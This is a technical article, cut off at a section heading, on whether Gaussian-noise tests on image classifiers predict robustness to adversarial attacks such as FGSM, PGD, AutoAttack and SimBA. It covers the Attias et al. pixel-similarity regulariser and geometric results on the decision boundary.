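# Using a Gaussian-noise test to predict robustness to stronger adversarial attacks

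## Noise tests, adversarial attacks and what it means to predict one from the other

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Its clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images, kept out of training, that it labels correctly. Clean accuracy is a poor guide to what happens when the pixels change slightly, so researchers also run noise tests and adversarial attacks. In a noise test, they add a random value to every pixel and count how many labels are still right. In an adversarial attack, they search for a small change to each image that makes the classifier mislabel it.

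Adversarial attacks take far more computing time than noise tests, so a developer who has trained models under thirty settings (choices of training method, architecture or hyperparameters, such as the learning rate) may not have time to attack them all. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid, 2024) reported, from what it calls limited experiments, that settings of its training method tended to show similar trends under Gaussian noise and under other attacks. It concluded that a quick noise test is often enough to decide which settings go on to the slower tests.

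Whether a developer can use a Gaussian-noise test to predict robustness to stronger adversarial attacks depends on what the noise and adversarial tests measure, which attack the developer has in mind, and what it means for one test to "predict" the other.

### Average case and worst case

CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is a list of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. In a noise test, the tester adds a separate random number to each value, drawn from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. The model's noise accuracy at that σ is the share of test images it still labels correctly. For a single image, the tester can make many noisy copies and record the share that the model gets wrong, called the noise error rate μ.

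An attack has a budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to an image. Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that the model still labels correctly after a stated attack with a stated budget. Images that the model mislabels without any change count as failures, so adversarial accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) defines both kinds of robustness in terms of the error set, which is all inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Robustness to noise is the probability that a random noisy image falls outside the error set. Adversarial robustness is the probability that a clean image lies further than ε from its nearest error. The noise test therefore estimates how much of an image's surroundings the errors fill, while the attack tests how close the nearest error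 is. Errors can fill a tiny fraction of the surroundings even when the nearest one is very close to the image.

A classifier can be far more robust to random noise than to adversarial changes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added noise with σ = 1 to MNIST handwritten digits, which made them hardly readable, and a classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, computed for the particular model, reduced accuracy to zero.

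Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation of why random noise does less harm than an attack of similar size. Suppose the classifier is linear, so it multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves each of n pixel values by ε in the harmful direction shifts the total by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. Random noise has an expected effect of zero because its contributions are as likely to be positive as negative. Most of them cancel, and if the weights are of similar size, the remaining shift is typically around σ·m·√n. For a CIFAR-10 image √n is about 55, so with ε equal to σ the attack moves the total about 55 times as far as a typical draw of noise. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same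 reasoning to apply.

They also tried random noise as a defence. A network trained normally misclassified 89.4% of their attacked digits. Training on digits with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel reduced the error only to 86.2%, while training on attacked digits reduced it to 17.9%.

### Measuring the size of a change

A budget requires a way to measure the size of a change, and this literature mostly uses two measures, called norms. The max norm, written L∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. The Euclidean norm, written L2, is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

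The usual max-norm budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets every value move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in a digital image. A common Euclidean budget is 0.5. The two budgets allow quite different changes. Moving every value by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.7, more than three times the Euclidean budget. Moving a single value by 0.5 stays within the Euclidean budget but is about sixteen times the max-norm budget.

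A model can withstand one kind of change to its input and fail against another. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of attack-resistant classifiers, under several norms. Average robustness across the norms was 12.3 percentage points lower than max-norm robustness, and robustness under each model's worst norm was 23.5 points lower.

Gaussian noise has a Euclidean length of about σ√n, where n is the number of input values. At σ = 0.1, a noisy CIFAR-10 image is about 5.5 away from the original, eleven times as far as an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can move it. A noise test is therefore a poor substitute for a weak attack at the same budget, because it samples images much further away, in directions that mostly do little harm.

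### The attacks and what each one requires

Attacks differ most in what the attacker needs. A white-box attack uses the model's gradients, which show whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the model's loss (a number that grows as the model becomes less sure of the right label). A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, or adversarial examples made using another model.

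Four of the attacks that matter here need gradients.

- **FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction.
- **PGD**, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of the same kind and after each one pulls the image back inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard, usually starting from a random point inside the budget.
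- **APGD** is PGD with a step size that adjusts itself. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best image so far, so the user chooses only the number of iterations.
- **AutoAttack** runs two versions of APGD, an attack called FAB that looks for the smallest harmful change, and the black-box Square Attack. It counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced both APGD and AutoAttack.

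The others work without the target's gradients, which helps when those gradients are masked and point nowhere useful.

- **Square Attack**, from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, recolours randomly placed squares of the image and keeps each change that brings the model closer to an error. It needs the model's score for each class.
- **SimBA** steps along one random direction at a time, for instance a single pixel or a smooth wave pattern. It keeps the step if the model's confidence in the right class falls, and otherwise tries the opposite step. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, designed it for services that return confidence scores and nothing else.
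- **Boundary Attack** needs only the final label. As Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, describe it, the attack begins with an image so distorted that the model already gets it wrong, then wanders at random towards the original while staying wrong.
- **Transferred FGSM** computes FGSM examples on a substitute model and feeds them to the target. It needs no access to the target's insides, but it does need a good substitute. When Szegedy and colleagues passed examples between MNIST models, between 2% and 87% of them caused errors on the second model, depending on the pair.

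Attias and colleagues count Gaussian noise among their black-box attacks as well, though nothing in it searches for an error.

These attacks are not all scored the same way. The usual score for the Boundary Attack is the median, over many images, of the squared Euclidean length of the smallest change it found, divided by the number of pixel values. A higher score means a more robust model, but it is a distance, so it can't be compared directly with accuracy under noise. Most of the other attacks give an adversarial accuracy, which varies a good deal between attacks on the same model. The table shows results for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier (one trained on attacked images) from Mądry and colleagues, always with a max-norm budget of 8/255. The Square, APGD and AutoAttack figures come from Croce and Hein, who measured the model's clean accuracy at 87.1%.

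| Test | What the attacker needs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM transferred from a normally trained copy | A substitute model | 85.6% |
| FGSM transferred from a copy trained the same way | A substitute model | 67.0% |
| FGSM | Gradients | 56.1% |
| Square Attack | Class scores | 53.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps | Gradients | 45.8% |
| APGD | Gradients | 44.8% |
| AutoAttack | Gradients and class scores | 44.0% |

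Robustness here could mean 86% or 44%, depending on the attack. A noise score that closely tracks the results at the top of the table may track those at the bottom poorly, so any claim that noise predicts robustness has to name the attack.

Even the lowest accuracy measured under attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because an attack can miss errors that exist within the budget. Ford and colleagues point out that finding the true distance to the nearest error is NP-hard for every test image (no efficient method is known).

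Noise tests and adversarial attacks differ in how much computation they need. A noise test runs the model once per noisy copy. In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) attacked thousands of networks, using one gradient step per image for FGSM, 40 for PGD, 100 for APGD and up to 5,000 queries for Square. The standard version of AutoAttack uses up to 1,900 gradient iterations plus 5,000 queries per image.

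### Three meanings of "predict"

In the most demanding sense, prediction means estimating the adversarial accuracy itself. For example, a developer might measure 70% accuracy under noise and infer 38% accuracy under AutoAttack. This requires a numerical relation between the two scores that was fitted on previously attacked models and also holds for the new one.

A more modest aim is to put settings in the right order. Researchers measure agreement on order with a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1. Kendall's τ, which Jung and colleagues use, is the share of pairs of settings that the two tests order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. Spearman's coefficient is an ordinary correlation computed on the positions in the two rankings. Comparing models by rank is common. For example, *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) scored its models on clean, corrupted,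 FGSM and PGD images and compared their average ranks over seven datasets.

Or the noise test may only need to sort settings into pass and fail. A sensible pass mark includes clean accuracy, because making a model more robust tends to lower it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with the best ordinary ones and found average losses in clean accuracy of 7.7 to 29.5 points. Attias and colleagues pass a setting if it keeps at least 90% of the ordinary model's clean accuracy and beats that model on distorted images.

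Success in one of these senses does not guarantee success in the others. Suppose settings A, B and C have noise accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60%, and adversarial accuracies of 31%, 30% and 12%. The two orderings match (τ = 1), but the noise accuracies alone could not have shown that A and B would be nearly equal and C far behind. If the adversarial accuracies of A and B were swapped, one of the three pairs would be out of order and τ would fall to 0.33, but a noise threshold of 65% would still correctly predict which settings reach 25% adversarial accuracy.

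The reverse problem is probably more common in practice. Across fifty settings, τ can be high because the noise test separates the worst settings from the average ones, even though its ordering of the best five, which the developer cares about most, is close to random.

Attias and colleagues claim that noise accuracy can separate good settings from bad ones. This does not require noise accuracy to equal any other quantity, or even to rank the good settings in the correct order.

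### Two ways for a screen to go wrong

A screen can pass a weak setting or reject a strong one, and the second error is more harmful. If a weak setting passes, the developer runs one compute-heavy attack, which exposes the weakness, and loses only some computing time. If the screen rejects a strong setting, the developer never attacks it, settles for a worse one, and has no way of noticing.

If six of the thirty settings are strong, a lenient noise threshold that sends fifteen to AutoAttack, including all six, halves the compute spent on attacks without losing a strong setting. A strict threshold that sends five, four of them strong, cuts the compute to a sixth but discards two strong settings, perhaps including the best. Which threshold is better depends on how much compute each attack takes, though the lenient one seems the safer default for most developers. Overall agreement between the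 two tests doesn't reflect this tradeoff, because it counts sending a weak setting to AutoAttack and discarding a strong one as equal mistakes.

If the developer stops at the noise test, wrongly passing a weak setting becomes the worse error, because the model goes into use with a misleadingly high score and no later test to catch the mistake. Attias and colleagues' models, for example, improved under noise but showed no gain against SimBA. A developer who included SimBA in the follow-up tests would discover this after one attack run, but one who didn't would overestimate the model's robustness.

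## The experiment behind the claim

Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid studied a method of training image classifiers that has two hyperparameters, and they gave advice on using noise tests to choose the values. The advice first appeared in *A Brain-Inspired Regularizer for Adversarial Robustness* (2024). They later revised the paper under the title *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* and made the advice noticeably more cautious.

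### A regulariser that began with mice

The method is a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that steers training towards networks with a chosen property. It is based on *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019), in which Li, Brendel and colleagues tried to make a network represent images somewhat as a mouse's brain does. They showed greyscale photographs to mice, recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex, and measured how similar the activity was for each pair of photographs. Then they trained a ResNet-18 (a standard 18-layer network) to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images while also giving similar internal representations to photographs that had produced similar activity in the mice. The raw recordings were too noisy to help much, so Li and colleagues trained another network to predict the neurons' responses and used its predictions instead.

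Few developers have mouse recordings, but Attias and colleagues noticed that the similarities from the mouse data correlated highly with a much simpler quantity, the similarity of the images' pixels. To compute it for two images, they subtract each image's mean, scale the results to unit length and take the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for identical patterns, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a pattern and its negative.

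The training loss is then

L = L_task + α · L_sim

where L_task is the ordinary classification loss. L_sim adds up, over many pairs of images, the squared gap between the similarity inside the network and a target similarity, after a function (arctanh) has stretched out the values near 1 and −1. The first hyperparameter, α, sets the strength of the regulariser, and α = 0 gives ordinary training.

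The second hyperparameter is a threshold, Th, between 0 and 1. The target for a pair is 1 if its pixel similarity is above Th, −1 if it is below −Th, and 0 otherwise. With Th = 0.8, a pair with a pixel similarity of 0.85 gets the target 1 and a pair at 0.6 gets 0. The network therefore learns to represent images that nearly match pixel by pixel as if they were the same image. Attias and colleagues describe such pairs as adversarial versions of each other.

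Good values of α and Th vary with the data. In *Pixel-Based Similarities as Alternative to Neural Data in CNN Regularization*, a conference abstract on the same work, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) used α = 10 and Th = 0.8 for CIFAR-10 with pairs of ImageNet photographs, but α = 4 and Th = 0.2 for MNIST digits with pairs of digits. They tuned the two values for each combination of datasets, so a tuning method that takes little compute would save work every time someone applied the method to new images.

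### The selection rule

Attias and colleagues compare each regularised model with an unregularised one of the same architecture, using four accuracies. R₀ and U₀ are the clean accuracies of the regularised and unregularised models. R_D and U_D are their accuracies at a high level of distortion, which can be noise or an attack. A setting passes if

R₀ / U₀ ≥ 0.9 and R_D / U_D > 1.

The 0.9 is a choice that users can change.

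Here is the rule applied to two invented settings, with the ratio to the unregularised model in brackets.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Noise accuracy | Accuracy under transferred FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised | 90% | 30% | 35% |
| Setting A | 88% (0.98) | 36% (1.20) | 49% (1.40) |
| Setting B | 82% (0.91) | 54% (1.80) | 42% (1.20) |

Both settings pass whether the distortion is noise or transferred FGSM, so the two tests agree under this rule. They rank the settings differently, with B well ahead of A under noise but behind it under attack. A developer who wants any acceptable setting loses nothing by using the noise test. One who picks B because it has the highest noise accuracy gets the weaker model under attack and six points less clean accuracy. If B's clean accuracy were 80%, its ratio would be 0.89 and it would fail, whatever its noise accuracy.

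Some of the agreement between tests also comes from the rule itself. The clean-accuracy condition is the same for every attack, so a setting that fails it fails under noise, FGSM and any other attack. If eight of twenty settings lose too much clean accuracy, any two tests will agree on those eight, and only the other twelve can show whether noise predicts the attack.

The second condition is lenient, since a model that scores 31% under noise passes if the unregularised model scores 30%. Attias and colleagues also chose the range of distortions so that the unregularised model has low accuracy at the largest ones, where a gain of a few points produces a large ratio.

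### What they tested

The main experiments use a ResNet-18 that classifies greyscale CIFAR-10 images, with regularisation pairs from greyscale ImageNet photographs. Attias and colleagues trained seven models per setting, each from a different random seed, and averaged the results.

The comparison across settings used accuracy under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 and accuracy under FGSM examples transferred from an unregularised model. The FGSM max-norm budget was 0.02, about 5 of the 255 brightness steps. A greyscale CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the noise moves it a Euclidean distance of about 3.2, while the FGSM step moves it at most 0.64. The noisy images are about five times as far from the originals as the attacked ones.

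They also ran the Boundary Attack on 1,000 test images, repeated five times, with 50 steps by default. That is very few for an attack that moves toward the original image gradually. They ran no white-box attack on their own models.

The evidence that noise and attacks agree is a plot of the clean-accuracy ratio against the distorted-accuracy ratio for each kind of distortion. Attias and colleagues draw a point for each (α, Th) pair and shade the region where a setting passes. The caption gives distortion levels only for random noise and transferred FGSM. The Boundary Attack produces a distance instead of an accuracy, so it has no obvious R_D, and they probably left it out of this comparison. If so, the plot compares random noise with a single one-step attack transferred from another model. Agreement between Gaussian noise and other random noise, such as uniform or salt-and-pepper noise (which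 turns scattered pixels black or white), would be much less informative.

Attias and colleagues did not run an extensive sweep, and they do not state how many pairs the plot covers. They also give no rank correlation, and with only a handful of pairs, the noise and attack results can agree by chance. The appendix lists the pair they chose for each combination of datasets. The rejected pairs would be more useful for judging the noise test, since it might have ruled out a pair that does well under attack.

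A better answer would be fairly easy to get, because the code is public and one regularised CIFAR-10 model took about 34 minutes to train on a single data-centre GPU. Training twenty settings with seven seeds each would take roughly 80 GPU-hours.

That figure also raises doubt about how much compute the noise test saved in this case. Running 50 steps on 1,000 images five times takes 250,000 steps, most of which need only one or two runs of the model. Training for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes two million passes, each with an added gradient computation, so the short Boundary Attack takes much less compute than training the model. The noise test would save substantial compute with longer attacks. At 10,000 steps, the same protocol would need 50 million steps per model.

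### How the wording changed

In October 2024, Attias and colleagues wrote that their method "produces a consistent behavior across all the adversarial attacks that we use". They concluded that a user can pick α and Th using the simplest attack, such as Gaussian noise.

The revised paper calls the experiments "limited" and says that the trends "tend to align". This wording fits the evidence much better, and it allows for two results in the paper that do not align.

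### Two results that a noise test would have missed

Before they added the threshold, Attias and colleagues tried the plain pixel similarity as the target, with α = 10. This version did modestly better than the unregularised model under Gaussian noise and against the Boundary Attack. It did no better against transferred FGSM, and it did better under uniform and salt-and-pepper noise only at high noise levels.

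A developer who had run only the Gaussian-noise test would have seen an improvement and, assuming clean accuracy held up, passed the model without learning that one of the attacks was unaffected. Adding the Boundary Attack would have made the developer more confident in that mistaken decision, since its results agreed with the noise test.

Choosing the version with the higher accuracy under Gaussian noise would have worked better here than applying a pass mark. The thresholded target gave a substantial gain under noise, compared with a modest gain for the plain one, and also improved robustness to transferred FGSM. The selection rule would suggest the opposite, that noise is better for sorting into pass and fail than for ranking. But this is one comparison between two versions of a method, so it is little evidence of how well noise ranks values of α and Th.

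A defender of the original claim could fairly reply that the plain target is a different method, and that the claim was only about settings of the final method. But this narrows the claim a good deal. Developers who compare settings often change the method as well as its numerical settings.

The other exception is the missing gain against SimBA, and it concerns the final, thresholded method.

In a noise test, harmful and harmless changes largely cancel, while SimBA keeps only the harmful ones. A model can become much better at ignoring random noise while its confidence still drops along particular directions, and enough small drops eventually change the predicted label. Noise accuracy doesn't reflect those drops until the label changes.

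The Boundary Attack also searches, but its results correlated with the noise results. This may be because it usually starts from random noise, so its score after only 50 steps may still depend largely on how the model handles noise.

The SimBA result poses a different problem for a developer than the FGSM result. If no setting of the method helps against SimBA, the noise test has no useful settings to rank, so choosing α and Th by noise does no particular harm. But a developer could wrongly take the noise gain as evidence that the method makes the model robust in general.

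### White-box attacks on the earlier method

Li and colleagues ran white-box attacks on models trained with their mouse-based regulariser. Attias and colleagues found that the pixel-based version performed similarly to the mouse-based one under Gaussian noise, transferred FGSM and the Boundary Attack, so the earlier white-box results are the nearest available guide to how the pixel-based version would fare against such attacks.

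For each of 1,000 test images, Li and colleagues searched for the smallest change that produced any wrong label, and reported the median size of those changes. They compared the mouse-based regulariser with ordinary training and with two controls. One control used the same similarity table with its entries shuffled, and the other took its similarities from a layer of VGG19, a network trained on ImageNet.

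| Training | Median smallest change, max norm | Median smallest change, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| VGG19 similarities | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled similarities | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Mouse similarities | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The order was much the same under Gaussian noise. The mouse-based model was the most accurate, with about 50% at the highest noise level, and the unregularised model was the least accurate, with about 20%. Both controls fell in between. So among these four models, which share an architecture, the best and worst under noise were also the best and worst under strong white-box attacks. This supports the noise test better than the comparison with transferred FGSM does, because the white-box attacks had full access to each model and Li and colleagues searched over step sizes to find the strongest version.

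The gain is much smaller than the noise results suggest, though. Noise accuracy more than doubled, while the median size of the smallest change that causes an error, measured in the max norm, grew by only about a third, to 0.0034. That is less than one brightness step out of 255, so half of the images have an error within about a ninth of the usual budget of 8/255. Li and colleagues put the median for an adversarially trained model at 0.029, more than eight times as large. A model whose accuracy under noise rose from 20% to 50% would therefore still score poorly under AutoAttack.

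In a supplement, Li and colleagues tested newer versions of the models under four norms and found gains under all but one. According to the text, the exception was L0, which counts how many pixels change, but the caption lists L0 among the gains and leaves out the Euclidean norm.

### Why some attacks moved with noise

Any image or change to an image is a sum of wave patterns. High spatial frequencies are the fine detail that varies from one pixel to the next, and low frequencies are broad shapes and gradual shading. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* that the mouse-based regulariser works largely by making the network depend less on fine detail.

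They sorted the 15 distortions in CIFAR-10-C, a standard set of corrupted test images, into low-, medium- and high-frequency groups. The high-frequency group, which included Gaussian noise, showed the largest gains. They also measured the smallest changes to an image that fooled each network. Half of the power in those changes lay below 0.442 cycles per pixel for the ordinary network and below 0.316 for the mouse-regularised network, so an attacker had to use broader patterns against the regularised one.

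Attias and colleagues repeated this analysis on their pixel-based models, using the Boundary Attack with 10,000 steps, and found the same pattern. The regularised models gained most on high-frequency distortions, and the changes needed to fool them contained more low-frequency content. In the revised paper, they list the method's failure to help with some of the distortions as a limitation.

Gaussian noise has equal power at every frequency, but a two-dimensional image has many more high frequencies than low ones. The share of the noise's power below a frequency f is about πf², for f up to 0.5 cycles per pixel. Half of the power is above roughly 0.40, and only about 3% is below 0.1, where each wave is ten or more pixels long. A noise test therefore mostly measures how a model copes with fine detail.

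This may explain why robustness to transferred FGSM moved with robustness to noise. Attias and colleagues computed the FGSM examples on an unregularised network, and such networks are vulnerable mainly to changes in fine detail. A regularised model that has learned to depend less on fine detail therefore resists both those examples and noise. An attacker who works on the regularised model directly can use broader patterns, which the regulariser protects less and the noise test barely measures. SimBA adapts to its target in this way, which may be why the gain disappeared against it.

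The explanation does not account for the plain pixel target, which helped against noise but not against transferred FGSM. Li and colleagues also studied a network trained to predict the responses of monkey neurons. The attack size that fooled it half the time rose from 1.84/255 to 2.46/255, but the half-power frequency barely changed, from 0.316 to 0.306, so something other than a shift away from fine detail made that network more robust.

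Blurring provides a more direct test. Li and colleagues put a fixed blur in front of a ResNet-18 and trained it on CIFAR-10, and the network became more robust to both attacks and the corrupted images. The blur's width alone controls how much fine detail gets through, and for small changes in width, accuracy on noisy images ought to be a good guide to robustness against attacks. The relation eventually stops holding, though, since too much blur lowered accuracy on corrupted images.

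The connection was even weaker on ImageNet. The adversarially trained networks relied on lower frequencies than the ordinary network but scored worse on corrupted images. Li and colleagues suspect the cause was their low clean accuracy. If they are right, a developer who ranked the networks by raw accuracy on distorted images would have placed the adversarially trained ones below the ordinary network.

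## Why errors in noise imply errors nearby, and why the reverse fails

If a classifier has a flat boundary, its error rate on noisy copies of an image determines the distance from that image to the nearest error, and vice versa. Ford and colleagues found that many neural networks behave quite similarly.

### The linear case

A linear classifier with two classes divides the space of possible images with a flat boundary. Suppose a correctly classified image lies at distance d from it. Noise pushes the image in every direction at once, but only the push at right angles to the boundary can carry it across. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so this push is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ. The noisy copy is an error if that number exceeds d, which happens with probability

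μ = Φ(−d/σ).

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, so Φ(t) is the chance that a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The minus sign is there because Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative whenever μ is below one half.

Ford and colleagues give the example of a linear model that gets 1% of noisy copies of an image wrong at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is about 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 from the clean image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far as the error. With only three input values, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the error. For a given σ and error rate, the number of input values affects how far away the noisy copies are but not the distance to the nearest error.

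The noisy copies lie close to the surface of a sphere centred on the clean image, and the decision boundary cuts off the part of the sphere that the model gets wrong. In thousands of dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface is close to any given equator. A plane that cuts off even 1% of the surface must therefore pass very near the clean image.

The formula also shows that the distance to the nearest error grows slowly as the noise score improves. These are the distances for a flat boundary at σ = 0.1.

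| Noise error rate | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.01% | 0.37 |
| 0.0001% | 0.48 |

To withstand the common Euclidean budget of 0.5, a linear model can make only about three errors in ten million noisy copies. With a thousand copies per image, a tester can't tell such a model from one that makes an error every hundred thousand copies. More noise helps, but Ford and colleagues calculate that even at σ = 0.6 the error rate must be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away.

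### Random directions and the factor √n

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compares an image's distance to the nearest error with how far the image must move along a randomly chosen line before its label changes. In a space with n dimensions, a unit step in a random direction typically moves the image only about 1/√n of a unit towards or away from a flat boundary, so the image must travel about √n times the distance to the nearest error. This factor is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and nearly 400 for ImageNet photographs at the usual size.

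A more general theorem covers an attacker who can search only within a random subspace of k dimensions. The smallest change that causes an error is about √(n/k) times the distance to the nearest error. If k is 1% of n, the factor is 10, so a mostly random change with a little searching can still be too small to notice.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on 1,000 images for each of four networks, two small ones for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and two larger ones for ImageNet. With k between a quarter and a hundredth of n, the average distance was never more than 10% above the prediction. The results varied more from image to image as k shrank, and the smallest k tested was still well above k = 1, the purely random case.

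A noise test can be useful even when there is a large gap between random and worst-case distance. If every model had a flat boundary, the ratio of the two distances would be the same for all of them, and a noise test with enough samples would rank any set of models perfectly. The ranking becomes unreliable when the ratio differs between models.

### What curvature does

Fawzi and colleagues proved that the √n rule still holds for a curved boundary if the curvature is small enough. They define curvature as one over the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary, on whichever side has less room. For a single random direction on CIFAR-10, the theorem requires that radius to be at least 15,000 times the distance to the nearest error. The two-dimensional slices they drew through the boundaries of real networks looked nearly flat except where the boundaries of two classes met, but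 they didn't estimate the curvature directly.

The condition is strict because noise moves an image a long way sideways, parallel to the boundary, and over that distance even a slightly curved boundary moves measurably away from a flat plane. Suppose an image is 0.23 from its nearest error and the boundary follows a sphere of radius 100. After 5.54 of sideways movement, the sphere is 5.54² / 200, or about 0.15, away from the plane. The effect on the noise score depends on which way the boundary bends.

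| Boundary, with the nearest error always 0.23 away | Push needed to cross it | Noise error rate at σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bends away from the image | 0.39 | 0.006% |
| Flat | 0.23 | 1% |
| Curves around the image | 0.08 | 21% |

An attacker needs a change of the same size in all three cases, but the noise error rates differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

Real boundaries seem to bend away from the image more often than not. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) found that boundaries near natural images were flat in most directions and strongly curved in only a few, with a bias towards negative curvature. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) found the same bias in normally trained CIFAR-10 networks. In that paper's convention, negative curvature means the boundary bows away from the image. Adversarial training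 made the boundaries flatter.

A normally trained network therefore tends to make fewer noise errors than the distance to its nearest error would suggest, and an adversarially trained one loses some of this advantage. A developer who compares the two by noise alone may underestimate how much adversarial training has improved robustness to attacks. Paiton and colleagues also found that the training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. This is encouraging for developers who vary only the architecture, because their models probably have similar curvature.

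### How close real networks come to the formula

Ford and colleagues tested the linear formula on ordinary and noise-trained networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. If the boundary is flat, that error should be at a distance of 2.33 times the noise level.

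The medians of most groups of 50 images fell close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained model was furthest from the line, and its errors were further away than the formula predicts. Flatter boundaries would explain part of this, but a perfectly flat boundary would only bring the model up to the line. PGD can also miss the nearest error, which makes the measured distances too long, and the search stopped at a distance of 1.

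The plots mainly compare images within a model. Images that tolerate more noise also tend to be farther from errors. This is good evidence that the two are linked, but five models are too few to show how well a noise test would rank thirty settings.

One CIFAR-10 image illustrates the link. An ordinary model misclassified about 1.7% of noisy copies of the image at σ = 0.05, so the formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.11 from the clean image, and PGD found one at 0.12. Ford and colleagues then averaged many of the misclassified copies. The model also misclassified the average, which was only 0.33 from the clean image, although a typical noisy copy at that σ is about 2.8 away. Averaging cancels the sideways movements, which differ from copy to copy, and keeps the movement towards the boundary, which the errors share.

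The formula did less well on an ImageNet photograph of a panda. At σ = 0.08, the model labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle", which predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. PGD found one at 0.189. But when PGD was allowed any wrong label, it found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If the boundary with "indri" were flat, 38% of noisy copies would cross it. Unless the model mislabelled many copies as indri, the boundary must curve sharply away from the photograph, and a noise test would greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest error.

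### What holds for any classifier

Suppose that a share μ of the noisy copies of an image are errors, with μ below one half. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), whatever the shape of the error set. The median distance equals this bound when the error set is everything on one side of a flat plane.

If a model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 90% lie within 0.36. A model that is wrong on a few noisy copies therefore has errors close to nearly all of them. Ford and colleagues estimated these distances for five models by running PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, and the median distances were close to the largest that the models' error rates allow.

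However, the inequality applies only to the noisy copies, which lie 5.54 from the clean image. A classifier could correctly classify every point within Euclidean distance 5 of the clean image and misclassify 1% of the noisy copies beyond that. It would satisfy the inequality and still withstand any attack on the clean image with a budget below 5.

If we also assume that each wrong class occupies a convex region, one with no dents or holes, then errors in noise imply an error near the clean image. Such a region lies entirely behind a flat plane through its point nearest the clean image, so noise lands in it with probability at most Φ(−d/σ). CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes, so the total error rate is at most 9Φ(−d/σ). An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 then guarantees an error within 0.31 of the clean image. This is slightly weaker than the 0.23 for a single flat boundary, but it holds however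 sharply the boundaries bend away from the clean image.

The assumption can fail, as Ford and colleagues found when they tested an adversarially trained MNIST model from Mądry and colleagues that resists small max-norm changes. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, it classified 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary model. With random pixels turned black, the scores were 27.5% and 81.4%. Earlier work had found that the robust model thresholds its input, treating each pixel as roughly black or white. If the threshold is at half brightness, any change below 0.5 to a black pixel has no effect. But noise with σ = 0.3 pushes about 5% of black pixels past the threshold, which could mean dozens of flipped pixels per digit. The errors surround the image at a moderate distance, so noise often lands on them even though none is within the attack's reach, and a developer who screened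 with noise would have rejected this model.

### An error that noise almost never hits

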